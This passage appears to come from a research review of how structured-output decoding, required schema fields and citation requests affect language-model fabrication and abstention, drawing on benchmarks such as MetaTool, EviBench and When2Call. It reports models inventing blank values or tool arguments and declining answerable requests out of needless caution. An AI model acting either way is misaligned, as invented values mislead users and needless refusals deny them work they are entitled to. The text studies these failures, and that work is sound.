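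Masking can also make the software frequently return a value to which the model gave a very low probability, because real values often take several tokens and the software checks them one at a time. For example, an enum might permit only "no complaint" and "frustrated", while the model puts 0.900 on "no evidence", 0.001 on "no complaint" and 0.099 on "frustrated". The first token "no" is permitted because "no complaint" begins with it, and it has a probability of 0.901. After "no", the only permitted continuation is "complaint", so the software returns "no complaint" about 90% of the time. If the software instead rescaled the probabilities of the two permitted values to sum to 1, it would return "no complaint" 1% of the time. *The Format Tax* describes methods that approximate this second result, because computing it exactly is impractical for long outputs.

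Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the format permits that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. This is because the mask divides the probability of each permitted token by a number no greater than 1. A required enum with no escape value does not meet the first condition when the evidence is missing, because the correct answer is not on the list. The proof also concerns only one exact string. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it does not fit the format, so they do not count it as a loss when the mask blocks an honest sentence.

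### Tool selection with "None" always available

Lee's main experiment tested whether models decline less often under a mask that still lets them decline. It used 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark in which a model must pick a suitable tool from a list. Each request appears in two versions, one with a suitable tool among ten candidates and one with ten unsuitable tools. The correct answer is "None" when no tool is suitable, and every prompt includes this rule.

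Lee ran every prompt under three conditions:

- The model writes freely, with up to 256 tokens.
- The software stops the model at the end of the first line.
- The software stops it at the first line and also permits only the ten tool names and "None".

The experiment used 36,000 requests across three Qwen3 models, two languages, five random seeds and 400 items. The prompts were identical across conditions, so only the decoding differed. The table shows how often each model correctly declined when no tool was suitable, as a percentage, followed by the changes in percentage points.

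| Model and language | Free | One line | One line, masked | Effect of stopping | Effect of mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
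| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The largest loss, 29.5 points, was for the smallest model in English, and the mask caused most of it, even though the mask permits the model to abstain by answering "None". Lee ran the models at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token, so apart from ties and numerical noise, a mask can change an answer only by blocking one of its tokens. For example, the model may have begun an abstention with something other than "None", and once the mask blocked that opening, a tool name was the likeliest token left.

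Lee's measurements fit this account for the two larger models, which lost more abstentions when the mask removed more probability. In English, the 4B model lost 71% of its abstentions in the tenth of cases with the most blocked probability, compared with 9% in the tenth with the least. The smallest model showed no such pattern. Lee also wrongly predicted that Korean requests would do worse than English ones because their answers would put more probability on blocked tokens.

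The smallest model's Korean results show why the middle condition was necessary. Stopping the model after one line lowered its score by 20 points, and adding the mask then raised it by 19.5. An experiment that compared only free writing with masked output would have found almost no effect, because these two large effects nearly cancel.

Across all six rows, the mask turned 698 wrong answers to these requests into correct abstentions. Lee found that 545 of those outputs had contained no readable answer in the one-line condition, including 325 of the 330 in the row with the most repairs. In many of these cases, early stopping had cut the model off before it named a tool or declined. The mask guarantees that the line contains one of eleven legal answers, and sometimes that answer is "None". The scoring rule had not marked a correct decision wrong in any of the 698 cases, so the mask did not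 uncover judgments that bad formatting had hidden.

The mask also lost more correct abstentions than it gained. The accuracies in the table imply that about 1,180 correct abstentions in the one-line condition became tool calls under the mask.

A mask also mainly repaired format in another tool-calling experiment. Verma (2026) enforced a schema on function calls in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of experiments on running language models. For Qwen3-8B, the share of outputs that a parser could read rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The schema changed nothing for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which already wrote valid calls every time.

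Lee's experiment covers one model family, with at most 4 billion parameters, and uses plain-text prompts where most applications would use chat messages. In a separate check with chat messages, the same models produced far fewer unreadable outputs, but a mask would have removed more probability at the first token. In a typical deployment, masking might therefore repair fewer outputs and do more harm, though Lee did not run the full experiment with chat messages. A needless tool call is also not quite a fabrication, since a tool's name does not state a fact. The experiment does show that, for the same model and prompt, the chance of the model using an escape value depends on how the software decodes its output.

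### The dispute over accuracy

A larger group of studies tests whether structured output makes models worse at questions with correct answers. The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared ordinary prose with three ways of getting a format: a mode that enforces JSON, an instruction to use the format, and a second step that converts a prose answer. Stricter formats hurt reasoning but could help with classification. With the JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset. *Let Me Speak Freely?* suggests this is because the mode limits the answers a model can choose from.

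Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a blog post that re-examined the dispute, found the reply convincing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it traced most of the reported loss to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of another model to parse the answers. The post did not conclude that formats are harmless.

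Much of the later work investigates the cause of the loss. *The Format Tax* attributes it to the instruction, and Verma to the decoder. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formats hurt only models near the limit of their ability, while Nguyen and colleagues find that enforcement helps. The studies use different models, tasks and baselines, which explains a good part of the disagreement. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

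| Study | Models | Task | Baseline | Change from asking | Further change from enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight, 3B to 32B | Hard math, science and logic | Free prose | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | School math | Free prose | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b | School math | Free prose | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | School math | Free prose | −3.4 | −25.3 |
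| Fan | Haiku 4.5 | Competition math | Prose with equally detailed instructions | −28.2 | not tested |
| Fan | GPT-4o-mini | Competition math | Prose with equally detailed instructions | −19.3 | not tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten open-weight, 1.7B to 27B | Joining letters, math | Same prompt and format, no mask | not compared | gains of up to 17.4 |

*The Format Tax* compared many combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant loss or gain, 36 already had one when the prompt only asked for the format. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues think a request for a format leads models to write out less of their reasoning. Structured outputs were usually shorter than prose answers to the same question, and answers were most likely to change from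 right to wrong where the length had changed the most.

Verma's opposite conclusion depends on Llama. Without that model, enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 points in one case and 4.4 in another, differences Verma describes as noisy. Verma doesn't explain Llama's 25-point drop in the chapter. When only asked for JSON, Llama may have written some working first, which the mask would have prevented. In Verma's first attempt at the experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 27% in free prose, far below its usual 92% or so, because Verma had left its thinking mode on and the token limit cut off most responses before the answer. Verma noticed and ran it again, but a similar error would be easy to miss in a less familiar model.

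Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, which allows a closer comparison. On the MATH-500 problems in *The Format Tax*, asking for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 6.5. On Verma's school problems, asking for JSON raised its score and enforcement made little difference. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the task, the schema or the test setup. Harder problems need more written working, which fits the explanation that formats hurt performance by leaving less room for it.

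Fan's results are consistent with this, and they also show how much depends on the schema. In *The Format Tax*, three recent closed models, Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy. Haiku's accuracy on the math problems there rose slightly when the prompt asked for JSON. In Fan's test, it fell from 88.7% in free prose to 52.5% in JSON. But Fan's schema was very long, with fields for the known values, the approach, and a check of each step, and a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, and with a schema that had a single field for reasoning, it did at least as well as in prose. Most of its apparent loss therefore came from truncation. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and did not recover with a higher one, so its loss needs another explanation.

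Fan presents Sonnet 4.6 as a strong model that formats do not harm, with scores of 88.7% in JSON and 89.3% in prose. Two later reruns with the long schema gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same, so the claim that formats do not harm it looks weaker than the paper suggests. The evidence that formats harm Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, is also weak. Its score on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net difference of seven problems out of 133, which could be chance.

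None of Fan's tests used a mask, but one forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call. The model wrote almost no reasoning outside the call, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model usually answered without it and scored 57%.

Nguyen and colleagues report gains partly because they measure only the effect of the mask. They keep the prompt and expected format the same, so any harm from the request affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Many of their masks also add information. In one task, the model joins the last letters of four names, and the mask permits only four-letter answers, so a gain is expected. In their results, several models still do worse when reasoning inside JSON than when reasoning freely. They attribute this to the prompt, as does *The Format Tax*. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the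 same researchers, applied the mask only after the model had finished reasoning, and found that ordinary masking gave very uneven results across tasks.

Two broader studies also suggest that no single figure can describe how much structure hurts performance. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven models and found that masks often helped base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but often made instruction-trained models worse at generation tasks. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, criticize earlier comparisons for weak controls. According to Fan, their own study found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

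For most open-weight models, asking for a format seems to reduce accuracy more than enforcing it does, and several recent closed models lose little from either. But some combinations of model and format fail badly. In *The Format Tax*, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on math when the software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. It had no such trouble with enforced JSON, and an older model in the same family handled the same XML prompt well. A developer would have to test the specific model and schema together to find a problem like this.

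### Wrong answers and invented ones

Lower accuracy on answerable questions doesn't show that a model fabricates answers to unanswerable ones. The problems in the accuracy studies have correct answers, so a model that gets the arithmetic wrong has made an ordinary mistake. The scoring gives no credit for declining to answer, so a model that invented a value for every blank field could still get full marks. Usman similarly criticizes earlier work on formats for measuring correctness on answerable tasks rather than fabrication.

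In Lee's experiment, the masked condition raised accuracy on requests that needed a tool by 10 to 63 points compared with free writing, across all six combinations of model and language. The biggest gains are partly an artifact of scoring, because the 4B model often named several tools when it wrote freely, which counted as wrong, and the mask forced it to name one. But in five of the six combinations, the mask also made models less likely to decline when no tool was suitable, which a benchmark with only answerable requests would have missed.

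A model's accuracy in JSON also doesn't predict how it will handle a blank field. Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy with JSON output in *The Format Tax*, but it made up reactions in more than half of Usman's forms with escape values.

Barali and Paudel compare asking and enforcing more directly, using 105 documents that contained none of the requested items. Showing a minimum of one entry in the prompt, without enforcing it, raised the share of outputs that listed something from 34.9% to 42.3%. Enforcing that minimum with the same prompt and schema raised it to the 82.4% already mentioned. The request added about 7 points and enforcement another 40. This is the reverse of the pattern in *The Format Tax*, because the mask had removed the empty list, which was the correct answer.

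Not all of those entries would be fabricated. In Barali and Paudel's tests, the decoder enforced a minimum of three or five entries on documents that contained fewer of the requested items, or none. Their matching program classed 79.6% of the extra entries as real text of the wrong kind, such as an email's sign-off listed as a request.

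## Blank fields in documents and missing arguments in tool calls

Usman's tickets and posts never contained the evidence that the form asked for. In ordinary use, a company runs one schema over thousands of invoices or tax returns, and each document leaves some fields blank. A tool-calling assistant has a similar problem when the user leaves out a required argument. Benchmarks exist for both tasks, but few report how often models fill in the missing values. They vary the evidence, the decoding, the model's training, or its chance to ask the user, but none compares the same field as required and as optional, so they can't show that the requirement causes fabrication.

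### Omission and fabrication

A model can give a field a value, set it to an explicit null, or leave out the key altogether. For a loan contract schema with a guarantor field, the output might contain `"guarantor": "ABC Corp"`, `"guarantor": null`, or no mention of a guarantor, and which of these is right depends on the contract.

| | Output has a value | Output has null | Output has no key |
|---|---|---|---|
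| Contract names a guarantor | Correct, or a wrong value | Omission | Omission |
| Contract names no guarantor | Fabrication | Correct | Correct if the key is optional |

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three states because an omission loses a true fact, while a fabrication (which the paper calls a "hallucination") may put false information into whatever system uses the output.

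Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), whose unrelated benchmark is also called *ExtractBench*, treat an omitted key as a null. Their score gives credit for a correct null but penalizes omissions and fabrications equally. On a form with 100 single-value fields, 40 of them blank, a system that misses ten of the printed values and leaves every blank alone gets 90 fields right. So does a system that reads every printed value but fills ten of the blanks with made-up values. Precision and recall often separate errors like these, but here each system gets 90% on both, because both measures count every single-value field.

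Checkboxes need their own rule. An empty box on a page is evidence, so the right value is false. If the whole page is missing from the filing, the right value is null, because nothing supports "false". Zhang and colleagues follow this rule in their answer key, though their scoring accepts either value for some boxes.

### Two benchmarks, no fill rate

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families on 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, résumés and company financial reports, with 12,867 hand-annotated values. Only 107 of 210 outputs were valid JSON that fit the schema, and all 42 attempts at the 369-field schema for financial reports failed. In the valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed. The main results don't show how many fields had no answer, or how many of the failed fields were wrong values, omissions or fabrications. The scoring method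 could separate these types of failure, so it is a pity that the paper focuses on validity.

They then repeated all 210 attempts with each provider's own schema enforcement. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, mostly because every provider rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs before. Ferguson and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that a model struggling with a prompted schema can skip a field or return null, and enforcement may remove that option. If the model then filled the field with invented content, this would be direct evidence for the effect Usman describes. But the comparison covers only validity and pass rates, so it can't show whether this happened.

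Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, totaling 4,869 pages. They prompted the general-purpose models to use null for anything not in the document. They call over-extraction, "inventing a value for a field that is actually blank", the characteristic failure on dense forms, but don't report how often it happened.

The systems' overall scores don't measure that rate, because a system also gets zero for a document when it returns nothing. Scores on dense documents ranged from 54.4% to 95.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 35 documents with more than 150 fields because it returned nothing. The share of blank fields is also hard to determine. Of the 16,534 entries that people checked on the scanned forms, about 16% have no box drawn around a value on the page, mostly because the form leaves the field blank. That share seems low, since 18 of the tax filings have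 schemas with more than 1,300 fields each, or over 24,000 in total.

One of their examples shows both kinds of error on a single page. A payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme, gives a status for each claim but leaves the status of each service line blank. The extraction service Datalab copied the claim's status into the blank, so a line on an approved claim came back as "APPROVES". Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, correctly returned null for the line's status but left out the allowed amounts of $716 and $696, which were printed on the page.

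This is closer to misreading the page than to making something up, as is returning a decoy price in Earn Honest Dollar's test. But nothing on the page supports the value as that line's status, and someone querying the database later would not know that the line had no status.

These errors could also get into the answer key. For real documents other than the scanned forms, a value becomes the expected answer when several extraction systems all return it, usually without a person checking. If every system filled the same blank with the same nearby value, the benchmark would score the mistake as correct. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by using systems from different model families, and a person reviews every field of the scanned forms.

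### A benchmark with no blanks

Some benchmarks can't detect the problem because their source texts are built to supply every requested value. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 23 models on converting 995 emails, such as sick-leave requests and support tickets, into JSON. GPT-4o had generated complete records and then written an email from each one, and the researchers corrected or removed any mismatched pairs.

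Every field therefore has an answer in the email, so null is always wrong. As in the studies of format and accuracy, a model would not be penalized for filling every blank, but it would score worse if it were slightly too careful and left some null.

The study does vary how the software handles the schema, and the results are suggestive. Across all models, adding enforcement to a prompt that already contained the schema cut the number of missing keys and values from 2,879 to 1,169. Milder mistakes, mainly wrong values and extra keys, rose from 14,171 to 20,652. But enforcement also made nearly 1,600 previously unreadable outputs readable, so their mistakes were now counted too.

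DeepSeek-R1 14B gives a cleaner comparison, because only one of its outputs was unreadable without enforcement. With the schema in the prompt alone, it got 433 emails entirely right, left out a value in about 43, and gave a wrong value in about 541. With enforcement, it got 364 entirely right, left out a value in 3, and gave a wrong value in 631. The drop in omissions and rise in wrong values suggest that a model under enforcement tends to write something where it would otherwise have left a gap. These errors aren't strictly fabrications, because the right answers were in the emails. Tenckhoff and colleagues would have needed emails with missing details to find out what the model writes when the answer isn't there.

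### Products with missing or conflicting evidence

*EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models answer without adequate evidence. Its 3,182 questions concern products in shopping livestreams, and each comes with some mixture of images, video frames, speech and text. The model returns a JSON record with its choice among four candidate responses, a factual value, the sources it used and a flag for abstaining. When it abstains, it should leave the factual value empty.

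Models should abstain on 668 of the questions (21%). The evidence is missing for 242 of these and conflicts for the other 426, as when a size chart lists a measurement as 52 cm and the product description lists it as 55 cm. A further 1,720 questions lack one or more sources but remain answerable. For example, a photo may show that a garment has long sleeves even though the video is missing. Models that abstain whenever a source is missing will get these questions wrong.

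The ten models varied widely. GPT-5.5 failed to abstain on 3.0% of the 668 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 on 9.0%, GPT-5.2 on 25.5%, and the four open-weight models on between 44% and 84%. All ten also abstained on some of the questions they could have answered, from 16% of them for GPT-5.5 to 33% for the worst model. GPT-5.5 wrongly answered about 20 questions and wrongly declined about 407, so needless caution is the more common problem for a model like this.

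These rates combine questions with missing evidence and questions with conflicting evidence, and overlooking a conflict is a different error from filling a blank. The totals still limit what the failure rate for missing evidence alone could be. GPT-5.5 failed 20 times in all, so its rate on the 242 questions with missing evidence is at most about 8%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B abstained correctly 106 times in all, so it must have answered at least 136 of those 242 questions, or 56%.

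Shan and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate" of 11% to 32%, but it is a poor measure of how often models fill in blanks because it also counts wrong answers to answerable questions and citations of sources that the model did not have.

### Training on pairs of evidence

The four open-weight models improved a great deal with training. Shan and colleagues first fine-tuned them to imitate correct records for 7,996 questions. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

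The reinforcement learning uses two versions of the same question with different evidence. One version might include a photo that shows the sleeves, while the other has nothing that does. The model should answer with the photo and abstain without it. It writes two responses to each version, and the program scores every pairing of a response *i* to one version with a response *j* to the other:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{r_i + r_j}{2} + 0.25\,C_{ij}$$

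*r* is the score of a single response, and *C* is a weighted count of the fields that both responses got right. A model that always answers, or always abstains, fills in the abstention field correctly for only one version of this question, so it misses that part of the bonus. The single-response scores also penalize answering without evidence more heavily than abstaining needlessly. Each response is then compared with the other response to the same version, using their average scores over the pairings.

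The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered when it should have abstained, and the percentage it abstained from when it should have answered.

| Model | Wrongly answered: untrained | After fine-tuning | After paired training | Wrongly abstained: untrained | After fine-tuning | After paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 84.1 | 47.0 | 40.9 | 26.2 | 22.5 | 15.6 |
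| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 77.4 | 16.8 | 10.9 | 27.2 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| TLive-Omni-4B | 52.7 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 27.3 |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 44.3 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 32.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The paired training then reduced wrong answers by another 6 to 8 points without making any model more cautious than it was after fine-tuning. TLive-Omni-4B still abstained needlessly more often than it had before any training, which offset some of its gain. The paired training lowered the broader hallucination rate by only 1 to 2.5 points.

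The bonus for fields correct in both versions appears to matter. When Shan and colleagues removed it, all four models performed about as they had after fine-tuning. The test products were new to the models, but the question style and output format were the same as in training, so a model trained this way might not do any better with a tax form.

### When a tool call lacks an argument

A model uses a tool by writing a call, usually in JSON, with the name of the tool and its arguments. The developer describes the arguments in a schema, so a required argument is a slot like any other. Imagine a user who tells an agent, "Add that company to my watchlist," without having named a company. The tool might have this description:

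```json
{"name": "add_to_watchlist",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
  "properties": {"symbol": {"type": "string"}},
  "required": ["symbol"]}}
```

If the agent calls the tool with "AAPL", the symbol for Apple, it has invented the user's choice. The call is valid and Apple is a real company, so the tool would report success. Allowing null would not help much, because the tool cannot add a company without a symbol. Unlike a scanned form, the user can supply the missing value, so the agent should ask which company they meant.

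*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models prefer to ask for missing information. A language model rewrote requests that a tool could serve so that each left out one required argument. The right response to these 1,062 requests is a follow-up question. Another 1,295 requests have no suitable tool, so the model should say that it can't help. A further 1,295 include everything the tool needs.

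In the main test, the researchers prepared four responses to each request: a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement of inability and a direct answer. They counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its choice. The test therefore measures whether a model favours a call with a missing argument, but not what value it would invent. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

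| Model | Argument missing: called anyway | Argument missing: asked | No suitable tool: declined | Nothing missing: called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 | 60 | 6 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34 | 64 | 4 | 86 |
| xLAM 7B | 31 | 60 | 13 | 58 |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 69 | 27 | 17 | 97 |
| Minitron 8B, trained on *When2Call* examples | 27 | 71 | 40 | 88 |
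| Minitron 8B, trained on *When2Call* preferences | 24 | 64 | 66 | 77 |

Llama 3.1 70B called the tool almost regardless of the request. Both Qwen models asked for a missing argument most of the time but almost never said that no tool was suitable. For 46% of the requests without a suitable tool, Qwen 2.5 72B asked a follow-up question, although no answer would have helped. Asking for an argument and declining an impossible request are evidently different abilities, and a benchmark that only counts unwanted tool calls would not distinguish them.

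Making a Qwen model ten times larger had little effect on either ability. These models are from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Ross and colleagues compare requests with and without the information, but the tool requires the argument in both cases, so the figures also don't show what would happen if the arguments were optional.

### Letting the model ask

In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) let models write and run calls to real online tools. They created 599 incomplete requests by removing key details from complete ones. The model had only the ordinary tools in one condition, and in another it could also ask a person, who would reply with the missing detail.

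Before each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had enough information. The table gives the percentages for how often the model noticed that something was missing, completed the task, and asked the person.

| Model | Noticed the gap | Success, complete request | Success, incomplete request | Success when able to ask | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42 | 67 | 31 | 61 | 61 |
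| GPT-4o | 18 | 68 | 36 | 61 | 58 |
| Qwen 72B | 8 | 54 | 40 | 48 | 29 |

Asking for the missing information recovered most of the lost performance for the two commercial models. Llama 3.1 405B recovered all of it, rising from 25% to 53%, its score on complete requests. The smaller Llama 8B gained only 10 points. But even Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to ask for the missing information in 39% of the incomplete requests.

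With help available, GPT-4o still said that information was missing in only 21% of cases, but it asked the person in 58%. Rocchia found the reverse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spotted missing data when asked directly but often didn't mention it in its answers. In the Treviño study, the direct question may have understated what the models noticed, because the software skipped the task after a firm "no".

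GPT-4o completed 36% of the incomplete requests even when it couldn't ask for the missing details, and in nearly all of those cases it had responded that it had enough information. Treviño and colleagues explain that models often guess what the user probably means. For example, if the company's name is removed from a question, leaving "How is the stock performance today?", a model may report on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The graders, also copies of GPT-4o, could count that as a success.

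Whether this is fabrication depends on what the model does with the guess. The S&P 500 is a sensible reading of a vague question about stocks, and a reply that names the index lets the user correct it. The model has much less reason to choose Apple for someone's watchlist, and doing so changes the user's account. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a translation of their name without giving it, and the model translates the words "my name". A pass rate doesn't distinguish a sensible default from an invented argument that happened to satisfy the grader. The rise in success after asking doesn't measure how many invented arguments were prevented either, because the person's replies also supplied the information needed to finish the task.

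### Teaching models to ask

The last three rows of the *When2Call* table show the effect of training. After fine-tuning on public tool-calling data, NVIDIA's Minitron 8B favoured a call in 69% of the cases with a missing argument. Ross and colleagues think that such data has too few examples of responses other than calls. When they added 6,000 examples, divided equally between calls, follow-up questions and statements of inability, the share fell to 27%.

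They also tried preference training, which shows the model a good and a bad response to the same request and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. To stop the model from becoming too cautious, they used a correct tool call as the good response in half of the pairs. The bad response in those pairs was similar but lacked a required argument, had a wrong value, or left out one of several necessary calls. This training reduced the share of calls with a missing argument to 24%, and the model became much better at declining when no tool was suitable. It asked for missing arguments slightly less often than after training on examples.

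In Ross and colleagues' own test, preference training lowered the share of correct calls from 97% to 77% when nothing was missing, because the model now often asked a needless question or said that it couldn't help. On a separate benchmark of ordinary tool calls, its accuracy stayed at about 62%. Ross and colleagues conclude that the training strikes a good balance, but an assistant that mishandles almost a quarter of complete requests would annoy its users.

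Part of this loss may come from the scoring. In training, the model had seen questions and refusals worded like the prewritten options, which could have raised the probability it assigned to them. In a smaller test, the model wrote its own responses and GPT-4 Turbo sorted them into the four types. The model scored 66.1 overall in that test, compared with 52.4 in the main test.

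## Whether asking for references causes fabricated references

A reference is a template with fields for the authors, title, venue and year, and often for a DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for a paper. A request for eight references requires the model to fill in this template eight times. If the model invents some of the references, the user can't tell which without looking them up.

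Asking for references is always part of the cause of fabricated ones, in the trivial sense that a model that gives no references cannot fabricate any. In the experiments so far, the share of references that are fabricated depends heavily on the kind of paper requested, but the number requested has no clear effect on it.

### A form inside a list

The prompt in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks for a JSON list of references. Each entry must have authors, a title, a venue and a year, but the URL and DOI may be null. The prompt also requires exactly the requested number of references and adds "do not return an empty array". A model can therefore enter null for a DOI it doesn't know, but the prompt doesn't allow it to return fewer references when it doesn't know enough papers.

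Some references in published papers look like templates that a model only partly filled in. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) lists hallucinated references from computational linguistics conferences. One gives an author, a title and a year as if the work were real, but has a row of placeholder X's where the preprint's number should be.

### Invented works and wrong details

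A model can invent a work, or it can name a real work and get some of the details wrong. Many studies count both as hallucinations. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured only wrong details, because all 931 papers they asked about exist. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and authors and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a file format many scientists use for references. All three models could search the web.

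Of the 23,103 scorable fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct and 1.0% came from a different paper. The other 1.8% had no identifiable source, which is the study's definition of fabricated. Because errors add up over nine fields, only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

The models omitted a field more than five times as often as they invented its content. BibTeX allows missing fields, and the prompt did not list which fields to include, so a model could leave out an issue number without breaking any rule. Issue numbers were missing in 24.9% of cases and DOIs in 16.0%. Page numbers had the highest fabrication rate, at 4.5%, compared with 1.8% overall. The overall rate is probably too high, because a human annotator who rechecked a sample agreed with only 98 of the automated judge's 158 verdicts of fabrication. Rao and Callison-Burch did not run a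 version with every field required, so the study can't show that the optional fields prevented fabrication.

An early study by Walters and Wilder (2023), *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted references to nonexistent works separately from errors in references to real ones. As Rao and Callison-Burch recount, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Among references to real works, the volume, issue or page numbers were wrong 34% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4. These figures set a baseline for later work, but they don't measure the effect of asking for references, because every review needed them.

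### A control group that could not cite

Naser (2026) tried to supply the missing comparison in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. He or she asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI, and extracted 69,557 citations. A program looked up each citation in three databases of scholarly papers. The share it classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

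Naser also collected 3,030 answers on the same topics without requesting references, and none contained formal citations. Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic".

The control doesn't support that conclusion well. Its prompts told the models twice not to cite papers, so the zero shows that the models obeyed a ban on citations, not what they would do if a user simply asked them to explain a topic. The program that searched these answers for citations was also stricter than usual. It required two signs of a citation, such as an author with a year and the name of a journal, so it would have missed a passing mention of someone's 2015 experiments.

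Even with a better control, counting fabricated references would not show whether asking for references increases fabrication overall. An answer without references may still contain confident but unsupported claims, and Naser counted citations without checking whether the explanations were true. A model that lacks evidence might invent a study when the user wants references and a finding when the user doesn't, in which case the request would change the form of the fabrication but perhaps not the amount.

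There is a little evidence that asking for references reduces unsupported claims but increases faulty references. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims. Thirty-six documents is a very small sample for four systems, and "inconsistent" references may include real papers with wrong details. Still, the result suggests that an answer without references may contain other fabrications.

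### How many of Naser's citations did not exist

Naser's rates also depend heavily on the matching rule. The program scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched the nearest database record, and classed anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the citations classed as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and it found 71.

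If the whole band counts as real, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Haiku 4.5's falls from 56.8% to 22.8%. Most of the references Naser calls hallucinated therefore seem to be garbled references to real papers. Garbling still makes a paper harder to find, but it is a different failure from inventing a study.

### Recent papers and famous ones

The most informative comparison in Naser's experiment is between a request for the most important and influential papers on a topic and a request for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Both used the same system prompt, with an instruction to list at least eight papers and cite only papers "you are confident exist". Under the strict matching rule, the models hallucinated 55.0% of citations when asked for influential papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage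 points.

Both requests had the same minimum number of references and the same fields, so the requested format can't explain the difference. The models' training text probably contains many discussions of famous papers and few or none of recent ones.

These two rates are oddly high next to the rates for individual models. Both are also above the overall rate of 41.7%, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the totals must include other citations. These most likely come from another task in the study, in which models picked five papers from a supplied list. Those picks would usually match a database record and bring the totals down, though Naser does not explain the gap.

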